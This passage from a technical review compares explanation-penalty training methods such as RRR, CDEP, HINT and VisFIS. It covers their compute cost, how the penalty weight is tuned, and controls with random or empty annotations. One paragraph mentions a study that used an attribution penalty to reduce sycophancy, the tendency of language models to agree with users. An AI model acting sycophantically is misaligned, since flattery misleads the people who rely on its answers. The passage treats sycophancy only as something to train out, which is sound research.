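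Suppose a network has one pixel *x*, one hidden unit and the score *s* = *v* · ReLU(*wx* + *b*), with *v* = 2, *w* = 3, *b* = −2 and *x* = 1. The penalty is the squared slope of *s* with respect to *x*.

| Step | Calculation | What the program keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 3 × 1 − 2 = 1, so the unit is on and *s* = 2 × 1 = 2 | The pixel, the activation, and whether the unit is on |
| First backward pass | Slope at the unit: 2. Slope at the pixel: 2 × 3 = 6 | Both slopes |
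| Penalty | 6² = 36, which rises by 12 per unit of slope | The 12 |
| Second backward pass | Slope of the penalty for *w*: 12 × 2 = 24. For *v*: 12 × 3 = 36 | Nothing |

The second backward pass goes back through the first backward pass and then through the forward pass, where it also collects the gradient of the classification loss. The program therefore has to store the gradients from the first pass at every layer, as well as the activations. It also has to compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, which ordinary training skips.

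The first backward pass multiplies by the derivative of each activation function. Differentiating that pass brings in the second derivative, which is why Rieger and colleagues say that every component must be twice differentiable. ReLU is not differentiable at zero. Everywhere else its first derivative is 0 or 1 and its second derivative is 0, so the program treats each unit as fixed on or off when it computes the weight updates.

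As a side effect, the penalty can jump. In the example, *b* has no effect on the penalty while the unit is on, but if *b* drops below −3, the unit turns off and the penalty falls from 36 to 0 at once. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, describes such jumps in ReLU networks and argues that training on batches keeps them from causing much trouble. This is probably because, in a batch of 64 pictures, a jump in one picture's penalty moves the average by only a 64th as much.

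### Why the cost is a constant factor

The network that Heo and colleagues trained on half-picture decoys has 2,352 inputs and about 1.7 million weights. A full table of second derivatives, showing how the gradient for each input depends on each weight, would have about 4 billion entries and take up 16 gigabytes.

Double backpropagation never builds that table. Write *g* for the slopes at the pixels and *u* = *M* ⊙ *g* for the masked ones. Training needs only one weighted sum of the table's rows, and ordinary gradients can approximate it:

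$$
\nabla_\theta\lVert M\odot g\rVert^2=2\sum_d u_d\,\nabla_\theta g_d\;\approx\;\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big[\nabla_\theta s(x+\varepsilon u)-\nabla_\theta s(x)\Big]
$$

The right-hand side compares the gradient at the original picture with the gradient at a copy whose masked pixels have moved slightly. In the example, *u* = 6, so with ε = 0.01 the pixel moves from 1 to 1.06 and the slope of *s* with respect to *w* goes from 2 to 2.12. This gives 2 × 0.12 / 0.01 = 24, as before.

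*Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (2022) counts the matrix multiplications for a related penalty, on the gradient with respect to the weights. For a network of *L* layers, an ordinary training step needs 3*L* − 1: *L* for the forward pass, *L* − 1 to send the error back, and *L* for the weight gradients. With the penalty, double backpropagation needs 9*L* − 5, about three times as many. The same way of counting gives about 6*L* for RRR, because the first backward pass computes no weight gradients. RRR therefore needs about twice as many multiplications as an ordinary step, however deep the network is.

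Penalising the gradient of each of the *C* class outputs separately multiplies the computation needed for double backpropagation by *C*, as Etmann points out. RRR avoids this by summing the log-probabilities of all classes before taking the gradient.

### The same count for the other penalties

The multiples below come from counting the large matrix multiplications in one training step.

| Method | Extra work in each step | Multiple of ordinary training |
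|---|---|---|
| RRR | Slopes back to the pixels, then the derivative of those slopes | 2 |
| Expected gradients | The same, at a blended picture that needs its own forward pass | 3 |
| CDEP | Two copies of every layer, one for β and one for γ | 2 to 3 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | Double backpropagation, but only above the last convolutional layer | About 1.1 in a small digit network |
| TAP | Adding up activations that the forward pass has already produced | 1 |

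CDEP takes about as much computation as RRR. It needs no second derivatives, but it runs two copies of each layer and differentiates both. The lower figure for CDEP assumes that the program gets its prediction by adding β and γ, which sum to the logits. If the program also runs an ordinary forward pass, the figure is 3.

The figure for the Grad-CAM penalty applies to the digit network of Rieger and colleagues, in which the fully connected layers do about a tenth of the multiplications. RBR requires the most computation because its penalty already contains a second derivative, so training has to differentiate a third time.

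### Measured run times

Four studies timed these methods, each on a different graphics card. The next table gives each time as a multiple of the time for unpenalised training in the same study.

| Study and task | RRR | RBR | CDEP | Grad-CAM penalty | HINT | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and colleagues, digits | 2.4 | – | 3.6 | – | – | – |
| Friedrich and colleagues, digits | 5.1 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 | – |
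| Friedrich and colleagues, clothing | 5.1 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 3.6 | – |
| Heo and colleagues, skin lesions | 2.3 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, VGG-16 | 4.7 | 7.1 | – | – | – | 1.03 |
| Zhang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 3.1 | 5.3 | – | – | – | 1.05 |
| Zhang and colleagues, DenseNet-121 | 3.9 | Out of memory | – | – | – | 0.97 |

Rieger and colleagues' training times fit the count well. An epoch took 4.7 seconds without a penalty, 11.2 with RRR (2.4 times as long), 17.1 with CDEP (3.6 times) and 17.8 with expected gradients (3.8 times). The count predicts 2, 3 and 3 times.

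The times reported by Friedrich and colleagues fit the predictions badly. RRR took 492 seconds against 96 for the unpenalised network, more than twice the predicted time. The Grad-CAM penalty took 291 seconds, although it was predicted to add about 10% to the unpenalised time. An ordinary step in that study lasted about 8 milliseconds, so small fixed jobs such as stretching and normalising the heat map may account for much of the difference. On a large network, those jobs would take up a smaller share of the time. Friedrich and colleagues consider the Grad-CAM methods efficient enough for very deep networks.

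TAP is the only penalty that adds almost no training time. Its relative training time of 0.97 on DenseNet-121 is presumably noise, since a penalty can't make training faster. Training with counterexamples, which double the training data, took 1.9 times as long as ordinary training, less than with any penalty or reward in the same study.

Training on perturbed pixels is slower than ordinary training. In the lesion experiments of Heo and colleagues, IBP-Ex took 2.2 times as long as ordinary training and PGD-Ex 4.9 times. PGD-Ex combined with RRR, which did best there, took 7.0 times as long. By their table, IBP-Ex is only 2.2 times faster than PGD-Ex, although they write that it is ten times faster.

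### Is CDEP orders of magnitude faster?

Rieger and colleagues describe CDEP as "often orders of magnitude faster" than gradient-based methods, and Singh, Ha and Yu repeated the claim in 2021 without new timings. The measurements on small networks don't support it. CDEP took 53% longer than RRR in the paper that introduced CDEP, and 8% less time in the comparison by Friedrich and colleagues. When discussing the digit experiments, Rieger and colleagues say only that CDEP is similar to existing approaches.

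The memory figures point the same way. They are again multiples of unpenalised training.

| Network | RRR | RBR | CDEP | Expected gradients | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit network (Rieger and colleagues) | 1.7 | – | 2.5 | 1.7 | – |
| VGG-16 (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.2 | 2.0 | – | – | 1.0 |
| ResNet-18 (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.3 | 1.6 | – | – | 1.0 |
| DenseNet-121 (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.1 | Out of memory | – | – | 1.0 |

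Rieger and colleagues argue that gradient penalties more than double memory use, while CDEP adds a small constant amount. On their digit network, however, CDEP added more memory than RRR, 0.041 gigabytes compared with 0.019. They caution that the ratios will change with the network and the batch size. CDEP has to store β and γ for every layer until the backward pass, so its extra memory should grow with the network and the batch, as RRR's does. Friedrich and colleagues found that CDEP needed more GPU capacity than any other method they tried.

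The first half of the argument is better supported. RRR roughly doubled memory use on VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, though it added only 28% on ResNet-18. RBR ran out of memory on DenseNet-121 with batches of 16 on a 10-gigabyte card, so Zhang and colleagues trained it with batches of 8.

### The case with frozen layers

The stronger argument for CDEP applies when a pretrained network's early layers stay frozen. Rieger and colleagues say that CDEP then quickly becomes more efficient in both time and memory, but they publish no timings for this case. Their only evidence comes from the lesions, where RRR had memory trouble and they couldn't run expected gradients at all because it was too slow and needed too much memory.

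Counting multiplications gives a rough estimate of the possible gain. For one image of 224 by 224 pixels, VGG16 needs about 15.3 billion multiplications in its convolutional layers and about 0.12 billion in its fully connected layers.

- With β and γ stored in advance, a CDEP step takes about 0.7 to 1.1 billion multiplications per picture.
- RRR has to go through the frozen layers three times at every step: forward to the output, back to the pixels, and up again to differentiate the slopes. That takes about 47 billion.

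By this estimate, CDEP does 40 to 65 times less work, which is more than an order of magnitude. The claim is therefore plausible for frozen networks, though none of these studies measured it.

The gain depends on storing the outputs of the frozen layers. For all 21,654 lesion photographs, these would take up a manageable 4 gigabytes or so, but the photographs must then be the same in every epoch, which rules out random cropping and flipping. Without the stored outputs, CDEP has to run β and γ through the frozen layers each time, which brings the total to about 32 billion multiplications, only a third fewer than RRR.

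The speed also has little to do with contextual decomposition itself. A Grad-CAM penalty acts above the last convolutional layer, so it could use stored activations in the same way, though its map would be much coarser. TAP couldn't work here because the activations of frozen layers never change, so a penalty on them is constant and has no effect on training.

### Searching for the penalty weight

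The table lists the values of λ that two studies settled on after their searches.

| Study and task | RRR | RBR | CDEP | Grad-CAM penalty | HINT | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedrich and colleagues, digits | 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 | – |
| Friedrich and colleagues, clothing | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.1 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, digits | 0.001 | 10,000 | – | – | – | 0.001 |
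| Zhang and colleagues, chest X-rays | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ | 10⁵ to 10⁷ | – | – | – | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ |
| Zhang and colleagues, knee X-rays | 0.01 | 10³ to 10⁵ | – | – | – | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

In the study by Friedrich and colleagues, the best λ ranges from 0.1 to 1,000,000. A value from one paper cannot be reliably reused in another program. For RRR on decoy digits, the best λ was 10 in one study and 0.001 in the other, while Ross and colleagues had used 1,000. The scale depends on details such as whether the program sums or averages the penalty over the batch, and whether it takes the gradient of probabilities or of their logarithms. For the Grad-CAM penalty, λ stayed at 1 on both data sets, probably because normalising the map fixes the size of its values.

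TAP takes little compute per step but is not easy to tune. On the same chest X-rays, its best λ was 10⁻⁷ for VGG-16 and 10⁻³ for ResNet-18. RRR's best λ varied less, staying at 10⁻³ or 10⁻² in every X-ray run except one with DenseNet-121, where a λ of 10⁻⁷ effectively switched the penalty off.

Searching for a good λ can add more training time than the penalty itself. Zhang and colleagues tried ten values of λ for each method, in steps of ten. On VGG-16, one search takes as long as about 10 ordinary training runs for TAP, 47 for RRR and 71 for RBR, not counting repeats with different random seeds. Heo and colleagues tried four values of λ for RRR and four of weight decay. If they ran every combination, the 16 runs, each 2.3 times as long as an ordinary one, took as long as about 37 ordinary runs.

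Combining methods may make accuracy less sensitive to λ. For PGD-Ex with RRR on the half-picture decoys, accuracy stayed within 1.3 points as λ went from 0.1 to 1.5, but fell by about 5 points at λ = 5. Training with this combination takes roughly seven times as long as ordinary training and adds another setting to tune, the perturbation size.

### Runs that collapse

Friedrich and colleagues report that training occasionally collapsed to random guessing, most often with RBR, HINT and CDEP. The usual cause was an explanation term far larger than the classification loss, which made the gradients explode. RBR and CDEP are prone to this because their λ is so large that a modest rise in the raw term greatly increases the loss. The Grad-CAM methods became unstable when λ was too large.

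They remedied this by clipping the explanation term at a maximum value, mainly for RBR and the Grad-CAM penalty. If the program replaces any value above the maximum with the maximum, the term becomes constant and its gradient is zero, so the network trains as if it had no penalty until the term falls below the maximum for some other reason. Scaling the gradient down instead would keep the penalty active.

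Friedrich and colleagues also suggest a lower learning rate or a better balance between the two losses. Rieger and colleagues kept λ fixed but expected that setting it in proportion to the classification loss might make training more stable. Ross and colleagues advise matching the size of the two terms, which is a simple version of that idea.

### Larger models

The largest networks in these timing studies are image classifiers that fit on a single graphics card. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar penalty at a much larger scale to train models not to rely on a chosen concept, such as the background behind a bird. Like RR-ClArC, the method represents the concept as a direction *v* in one layer's activations. The penalty added to the loss is the squared attribution of the output to *v*.

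A penalty on attributions has been applied to image transformers and to language models with 7 to 32 billion weights. In the language models, the unwanted concept was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The penalty reduced sycophancy without changes to the training data and preserved general abilities. The largest of these models has more than 200 times as many weights as VGG-16, so such a penalty can be feasible at that scale.

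The design limits the extra computation because the penalty uses only the layers above the chosen one and involves one slope per example, along the direction *v*, instead of the thousands covered by a pixel mask. A program can estimate this slope without double backpropagation by shifting the activations slightly along *v*, running the upper layers again and comparing the outputs. If the chosen layer is halfway up the network, this adds about half the computation of an ordinary training step.

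## Controls with random, irrelevant and empty annotations

Masks take people time to make, and the penalty adds computing time, so it matters how much of a method's gain comes from the information in the masks. A penalty also changes training in ways unrelated to the shortcut. For instance, RRR can make the network less sensitive to the whole image, and any strong extra term makes it harder for the network to fit its training data. Either effect could raise accuracy on a decorrelated test set even if the masks marked nothing relevant.

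A random-annotation control repeats the training with meaningless masks. Suppose a penalty raises accuracy from 79% to 99% with correct masks and from 79% to 82% with meaningless ones. Then 17 of the 20 points depend on the masks:

$$
\text{mask-specific gain}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{correct masks}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{meaningless masks}}
$$

The formula assumes that meaningless masks do not lower accuracy. If they lowered it to 57%, the formula would give 42 points, more than the method's 20-point gain over the unpenalised model. In that case, the 20-point gain would be the better estimate.

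### What each control isolates

| Control | What it keeps from the real masks | What a gain under this control suggests |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed region away from the shortcut | Size | A general effect of the penalty, or an effect that spreads from the marked region to the shortcut |
| A random region for each picture | Size | A general effect, or masks that hit the shortcut by chance |
| The annotation inverted, so that irrelevant regions count as relevant | Outlines | A general effect |
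| Masks swapped between pictures | Size, shape and usual position | A general effect, or knowledge of where the shortcut usually lies |
| Empty masks | Nothing | Chance, or a term that stays active without a mask |
| A regulariser that needs no annotations | Nothing | A simpler change to training does the same job |

Some of these controls contain more correct information than they seem to. On the decoy digits, a 4 by 4 mask can sit in 625 positions. Masks placed at random in the 60,000 training pictures would cover the grey square exactly in about 96 and overlap it in about 1,500. RRR needs only a few dozen correct masks to stop the network from relying on the squares, so a gain with random masks wouldn't prove that the real masks are useless. Swapping masks between pictures provides even more correct information, because a quarter of the swapped masks would mark the right corner.

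A value of λ that suits correct masks may be far too strong or too weak for meaningless ones, so a strict control would need a separate search for λ.

### A rectangle at the edge of the picture

Friedrich and colleagues ran the broadest control, on six methods and two data sets. Their arbitrary mask is a rectangle of 5 by 3 pixels in the middle of the top or bottom edge, touching neither the digit nor the grey square. They also tried empty masks, and they kept the λ values they had picked for correct masks.

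The tables show the gain in test accuracy over the unpenalised network, in percentage points, with the published standard deviations over five runs. The last column subtracts the gain with the rectangle from the gain with correct masks. The unpenalised network scored 78.9% on digits.

| Digits | Correct | Rectangle | Empty | Correct minus rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | 19.9 ± 1.2 | 3.3 ± 6.4 | 1.0 ± 2.8 | 16.6 |
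| RBR | 20.2 ± 1.2 | −22.1 ± 39.6 | 1.5 ± 1.9 | 42.3 |
| Counterexamples | 20.0 ± 1.3 | 0.3 ± 3.0 | 0.2 ± 1.3 | 19.7 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 18.5 ± 1.8 | −4.2 ± 6.1 | 1.8 ± 3.0 | 22.7 |
| CDEP | 18.2 ± 1.8 | 17.8 ± 1.7 | 3.5 ± 4.5 | 0.4 |
| HINT | 17.7 ± 1.5 | 4.1 ± 9.0 | −0.4 ± 6.3 | 13.6 |

On clothing, the unpenalised network scored 58.3%.

| Clothing | Correct | Rectangle | Empty | Correct minus rectangle |
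|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | 31.1 ± 2.9 | 1.4 ± 4.4 | 1.3 ± 3.9 | 29.7 |
| RBR | 29.3 ± 3.3 | −37.3 ± 24.5 | 1.4 ± 3.9 | 66.6 |
| Counterexamples | 29.4 ± 3.3 | −1.2 ± 3.9 | −0.4 ± 3.1 | 30.6 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 20.3 ± 4.2 | 7.9 ± 4.4 | 0.5 ± 4.0 | 12.4 |
| CDEP | 18.4 ± 2.6 | 12.2 ± 4.8 | 6.0 ± 8.7 | 6.2 |
| HINT | −0.1 ± 4.8 | −3.2 ± 18.2 | −2.3 ± 4.7 | 3.1 |

RRR and counterexamples pass the control on both data sets. Nearly all of their gain disappears with the rectangle, and the rest is well within the variation between runs.

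On digits, the rectangle helped CDEP as much as the correct mask did. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that CDEP fails the sanity check and question its reliability. CDEP's good result with half masks is therefore little evidence of how well it copes with careless annotators, since a mask with no correct pixels did just as well. On clothing, about a third of CDEP's gain does depend on the correct masks.

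The Grad-CAM penalty is in between. With the rectangle annotation, it kept 7.9 points of its 20.3-point gain on clothing. Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, averaged over all positions, so a penalty at one position can lower a channel's weight everywhere, including at the grey square. This may account for part of the gain it kept.

RBR's mask-specific gains of 42.3 and 66.6 points are artefacts of how much the rectangle lowered its accuracy. Friedrich and colleagues presume that training collapsed to random guessing, and the published figures are consistent with this. In ten of the twelve cases with correct masks, the figure after the ± is the sum of the method's own standard deviation and the unpenalised network's. If the same holds for the rectangle, RBR's standard deviation was about 38 on digits, where it averaged 56.8%, and 22 on clothing, where it averaged 21.0%. Two runs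 at 10% and three at 88% would produce almost exactly the digits figures, and four runs at 10% and one at 65% would produce the clothing figures. RBR's runs seem either to have collapsed completely or to have ended somewhat above the unpenalised network.

### Empty masks and CDEP

With an empty mask, the RRR penalty is zero, so training should give the unpenalised network. RRR's gains of 1.0 and 1.3 points in the empty-mask column show how large a difference chance alone can make in this experiment. For HINT, an empty mask sets a target of zero everywhere, so the term still penalises the whole heat map.

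Friedrich and colleagues report that CDEP improved the network even with empty masks. The gains are 3.5 and 6.0 points, both smaller than their standard deviations. With each method's own spread, calculated as above, both gains are about twice their standard error. Five runs are too few to distinguish gains of that size from chance, so this experiment doesn't establish the claim, though it may still be true.

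CDEP might react to an empty mask because of the softmax step that Rieger and colleagues describe. An empty group of pixels has β = 0 in every layer, but the softmax gives it a positive score, so the penalty stays active. Friedrich and colleagues don't mention the softmax step, so it is unclear whether this happened in their implementation.

### What one rectangle can prove

The rectangle is an odd choice for testing CDEP because on digits it covers only black background. If the program stores black as zero, the rectangle's β is zero in every layer, and CDEP should give the same result as with an empty mask. Yet the gain was 17.8 points with the rectangle and 3.5 with the empty mask. Presumably the program rescaled the pixels so that black was no longer zero, or it handled the two cases differently.

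If black wasn't zero, the rectangle is a small patch of uniform shade, like the grey square. As with half masks, a penalty that weakens the filters' response to one flat patch could also weaken their response to the other. The rectangle would then accidentally annotate something that resembles the shortcut. CDEP's gain could also be a general effect of a very strong penalty (λ = 1,000,000). One can't distinguish these explanations with a single rectangle. Testing rectangles in several positions, some over textured parts of a picture, would help.

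If flat patches are interchangeable, CDEP might still remove a grey square that nobody has located, but probably not a printed tag on an X-ray. If the gain is a general effect, weight decay or another standard technique might achieve it with less effort.

The rectangle isn't clearly irrelevant in the clothing images, because coats and trousers often reach the top or bottom edge of the picture, where it may cover real evidence. This could explain why RBR collapsed more often there, although the far larger λ values of RBR and CDEP make both methods sensitive to any mistake.

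Despite these problems, the experiment supports one comparison. The same rectangle left RRR almost unchanged, so a good RRR score in this study depends on the masks more than a good CDEP score on digits does.

### Later controls on images

In Zhang and colleagues' 2023 X-ray experiments, random masks gave TAP about three quarters of the gain from exact masks on VGG-16 with chest X-rays. On ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, random masks produced lower scores than the unpenalised networks, so the benefit of exact masks there depended on marking the right regions.

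The knee results show how a control can mislead. On VGG-16, random masks seemed to produce more than a third of the gain from exact masks, but the remaining error was close to what a network would apparently get by giving every knee the same grade. Most of the apparent gain may have come from a network that had learned very little.

Without masks, RRR kept its accuracy on decoy digits in the 2025 study by Ghitu and colleagues, but in the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues its accuracy fell to that of the unpenalised network. The two results are compatible if weight decay produced most of the improvement in accuracy in the 2025 study. An empty mask tests only the effect of the penalty, so a study that tunes weight decay together with λ also needs an unpenalised model with the same weight decay.

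Of these controls, swapped annotations preserve the most information about where objects usually are. In *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026), 27% of the localisation gain remained with shuffled boxes. Some of that probably reflects useful knowledge about position, because people tend to photograph objects near the centre.

### HINT and self-critical reasoning

The best-known dispute about meaningless annotations concerns visual question answering, in which a network receives a picture and a question about it. The shortcut is in the wording of the question. In the training data of VQA-CP, a benchmark built to expose this problem, about 40% of the questions that begin with "what sport" have the answer "tennis", so a network can learn to give that answer without using the picture. The test set has a different mix of answers, so relying on this shortcut lowers accuracy.

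Selvaraju and colleagues used HINT to fine-tune a standard network, UpDn, on records of where people looked, which covered about 6% of the data. The table gives accuracy on the VQA-CP test set in per cent, by type of question. The last row shows an earlier method that uses no annotations and trains the network against a second network that receives only the question.

| Training | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
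|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.5 | 45.2 | 12.0 | 43.0 |
| UpDn with HINT | 46.7 | 67.3 | 10.6 | 45.9 |
| UpDn with adversarial regulariser | 41.2 | 65.5 | 15.5 | 35.5 |

HINT gained 7.2 points overall, but 22 points on yes/no questions and only 3 on the "other" questions. Dropping a habitual answer helps most on yes/no questions, because only one alternative remains. The adversarial regulariser gained 20 points on the same questions without any information about which image regions were relevant. This pattern already suggested that something other than better grounding might explain the gains.

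On the ordinary version of the data, where the mix of answers is the same in training and test, HINT raised accuracy from 62.9% to 63.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied HINT to image captioning. CIDEr, a standard caption score, rose from 0.90 to 0.92 on a split with unusual combinations of objects and fell from 1.06 to 1.04 on the ordinary split. In a survey with 1,000 responses, people found the HINT model's heat maps more reasonable in 49.9% of cases and the original model's in 33.1%.

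Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed that a network may use the right region for the wrong answer. In their example, the question is "What is the man eating?" and the correct answer is "banana". The network responds to the banana but answers "hot dog" because that answer is much more common in the training data. HINT only considers the correct answer, so it doesn't penalise this.

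Their method, self-critical reasoning, has two terms. Let *S*(*a*, *v*) be the slope of answer *a*'s probability with respect to the numbers that describe box *v*, added up. Let *a*\* be the correct answer and *I* a set of six boxes that are likely to matter. Then

$$
\mathcal L_{\text{infl}}=\min_{v\in I}\sum_{v'\notin I}\max\big(S(a^*,v')-S(a^*,v),\,0\big)
$$

$$
\mathcal L_{\text{crit}}=\sum_{a\in B}w(a)\big(S(a,v^*)-S(a^*,v^*)\big)
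$$

The first term grows when a box outside *I* matters more to the correct answer than *v*\*, the most important box inside *I*. In the second term, *B* contains up to five answers that the network ranks above the correct one. The weight *w*(*a*) is small for answers that mean nearly the same as the correct one, such as "cattle" when the correct answer is "cow".

Suppose *I* contains only the banana, and the slope for "banana" is 0.2 there and 0.5 on the table beside it. The first term is then 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If "hot dog" has a slope of 0.6 on the banana and a weight of 0.5, the second term is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.2.

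Wu and Mooney built *I* in three ways. Human attention maps gave 49.1% on VQA-CP, and boxes that matched the nouns in people's written explanations gave 49.5%. Boxes that matched the nouns in the question and answer gave 48.5% and required no extra annotation. The best earlier score they cite was 47.7%. Even in the original results, human annotation therefore improved the score by at most one point over an automatic rule.

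### The same gains from meaningless regions

Shrestha and colleagues reran both methods in 2020 with several kinds of cue. Irrelevant cues invert the human importance scores, so a region scored 0.9 gets 0.1. Random cues give every region a random score between 0 and 1, which either stays fixed or changes with each pass through the data. The figures are percentage accuracies averaged over five runs. In VQAv2, the ordinary version of the data, the mix of answers is the same in training and validation.

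| Method and cues | VQA-CP, training | VQA-CP, test | VQAv2, training | VQAv2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 84.0 | 40.1 | 83.4 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.7 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant cues | 71.2 | 48.0 | 73.5 | 60.3 |
| HINT, fixed random cues | 72.0 | 48.1 | 73.0 | 59.5 |
| HINT, changing random cues | 71.9 | 48.1 | 72.9 | 59.4 |
| Self-critical, human cues | 75.9 | 49.1 | 77.9 | 61.3 |
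| Self-critical, irrelevant cues | 75.7 | 49.2 | 74.1 | 59.1 |
| Self-critical, fixed random cues | 70.0 | 49.1 | 78.0 | 61.4 |
| Self-critical, changing random cues | 69.6 | 49.2 | 78.1 | 61.5 |

On the VQA-CP test, HINT gained 8.1 points with human cues and 8.0 with random ones, while self-critical reasoning gained 9.0 with either. Using human cues instead of random ones therefore added 0.1 points for HINT and nothing for self-critical reasoning.

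To check whether such small differences were statistically significant, they drew 5,000 subsets of the test questions and averaged each subset's accuracy over the five runs. They then compared the versions' averages with Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume equal variances. Between versions of the same method with different cues, every *p*-value was 0.3 or higher. Between any version and plain UpDn, it rounded to 0.0. A high *p*-value doesn't prove that two versions are equal, but the largest gap between cues was 0.2 points, compared with gains of eight or nine points over UpDn.

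Shrestha and colleagues also measured how often two versions were both right or both wrong on the same question. HINT with human cues agreed with the other HINT versions on 90% to 92% of questions and with plain UpDn on 84%, which they take to mean that the versions work in much the same way. But the three HINT versions with meaningless cues agreed with each other more often, on 94% to 97% of questions, so the human cues changed which questions the network got right, though not how many.

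On VQAv2, HINT lost 3.1 points with human cues and about 5 with random ones. Human cues also gave the lowest share of correct answers whose most influential region was outside the three most relevant ones. That share was still 70% for HINT and 80% for self-critical reasoning, so only a minority of correct answers were well grounded.

### A regulariser without annotations

Shrestha and colleagues propose that the extra terms make the network fit its training data less well, so it forgets which answers were common there. This helps on VQA-CP, where the test set has different common answers, but hurts on VQAv2.

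They tested this with a term that ignores the picture and simply pushes the score of every answer towards zero:

$$
\mathcal L=\mathrm{BCE}(p,t)+\lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(p,0)
$$

Here *p* is the network's probability for an answer, *t* is the target, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a yes-or-no decision. For a single answer, the sum is lowest at

$$
p=\frac{t}{1+\lambda}
$$

With λ = 1, as in their experiments, the loss is lowest when the network gives a probability of 0.5 to an answer that is certain to be correct. High confidence in any answer raises the loss, and in this data the confident answers are often the ones the network usually gives.

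| Pictures to which the term applies | VQA-CP, training | VQA-CP, test | VQAv2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed 1% | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |
| A changing 1% | 77.6 | 48.5 | 62.6 |
| All | 75.7 | 48.2 | 62.4 |

This matches HINT on the VQA-CP test, comes within a point of self-critical reasoning, and lowers accuracy on VQAv2 less than either method does. There is a strong case that the human cues added nothing to the accuracy of these two methods on VQA-CP.

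Shrestha and colleagues go further and argue that a network with genuine grounding should improve on both training and test data. That seems too strict. A shortcut, by definition, helps on the training data, so a network that stops using it can lose training accuracy for a good reason. With correct masks on the decoy clothing, RRR lowered training accuracy slightly but raised test accuracy by 31 points.

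The finding also doesn't automatically carry over to penalties on image shortcuts. In VQA-CP the shortcut is in the question, but the annotations mark parts of the picture, so they can't mark the question's first two words as something to ignore. A mask can directly mark a grey square in an image, which gives correct masks a better chance of having an effect that random ones can't.

### VisFIS: annotations that do matter

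Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, took up the challenge and looked for a way of using annotations that fails when the annotations are random. They combine the ordinary loss with four terms, each with its own weight:

- **Sufficiency.** The network has to give the correct answer when the program hides every box that people marked as unimportant.
- **Uncertainty.** When only the unimportant boxes are visible, the network's probabilities should be spread evenly over all the answers.
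- **Alignment.** The network's importance scores should point in the same direction as the human ones, as measured by cosine similarity.
- **Invariance.** The importance scores of unimportant boxes should be zero. This is an explanation penalty of the RRR type.

The program hides a box by replacing all the numbers that describe it with −1. Sufficiency and uncertainty therefore train the model on altered data, which is closer to training on counterexamples than to penalizing explanations.

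The experiments used three data sets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes with exact masks, GQA has photographs with questions built from templates, and VQA-HAT has photographs with human attention maps. Each was given a test set with a shifted mix of answers. The table gives UpDn's accuracy on these shifted tests in per cent. One control uses no annotations and hides a different random selection of boxes each time.

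| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Random boxes hidden, no annotations | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| Self-critical reasoning | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| Gradient penalty on unimportant boxes | 37.5 | 32.0 | 28.7 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random annotations | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

VisFIS does best on all three datasets, but with random annotations it does worse than ordinary training. The 10.5-point difference between the last two rows for CLEVR-XAI again overstates the benefit of the real annotations, because it includes the harm from the random ones. The fairest comparison is with the control that hides random boxes. It accounts for 2.3 of the 7.0 points VisFIS gained over ordinary training, which leaves 4.7 for the annotations. VisFIS beats the best result without annotations by 3.1 points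 on GQA and 1.9 on VQA-HAT.

HINT and self-critical reasoning gained almost nothing in this comparison. On VQA-HAT, Ying and colleagues scored only the "other" questions, on which HINT had gained just 3 points in its original test, so their results could not include the large gains on yes/no questions.

The CLEVR-XAI gain depends on the split. The longer version of the paper, *VisFIS* (2022), repeats the experiment on three new random splits, where VisFIS gained 2.4, 2.6 and 3.4 points over ordinary training, compared with 7.0 on the original split. On LXMERT, a larger pretrained network, the CLEVR-XAI gain was 1.1 points, from 73.8% to 74.8%, while random annotations reduced the score to 71.8%. The benefit of real annotations therefore seems reliable but often modest.

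### Random annotations for one term at a time

The longer version also contains the most informative control in this dispute, in which one of the four terms gets random annotations and the other three get correct ones. The figures are percentage accuracies on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test.

| Term | Ordinary training plus this term only | VisFIS with random annotations for this term only |
|---|---|---|
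| Sufficiency | 40.9 | 36.7 |
| Uncertainty | 38.3 | 41.9 |
| Alignment | 41.6 | 39.6 |
| Invariance | 38.9 | 44.2 |
| *None (ordinary training / full VisFIS)* | 36.8 | 43.8 |

Random annotations for sufficiency eliminate the gain. This makes sense because the program hides the same random boxes of a picture in every pass through the data, often including those that contain the answer. The network can learn those answers only from the question, which is the shortcut the method should remove. When the hidden boxes change on each pass, the network eventually receives every box, and hiding them helps a little.

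Using random annotations for the invariance term did not lower the score, which at 44.2% was slightly above that of the full method. This is the only one of the four terms that works like RRR, and on its own it gained 2.1 points, less than the control that hides random boxes. Correct annotations therefore made no measurable difference for the part of VisFIS closest to an explanation penalty.

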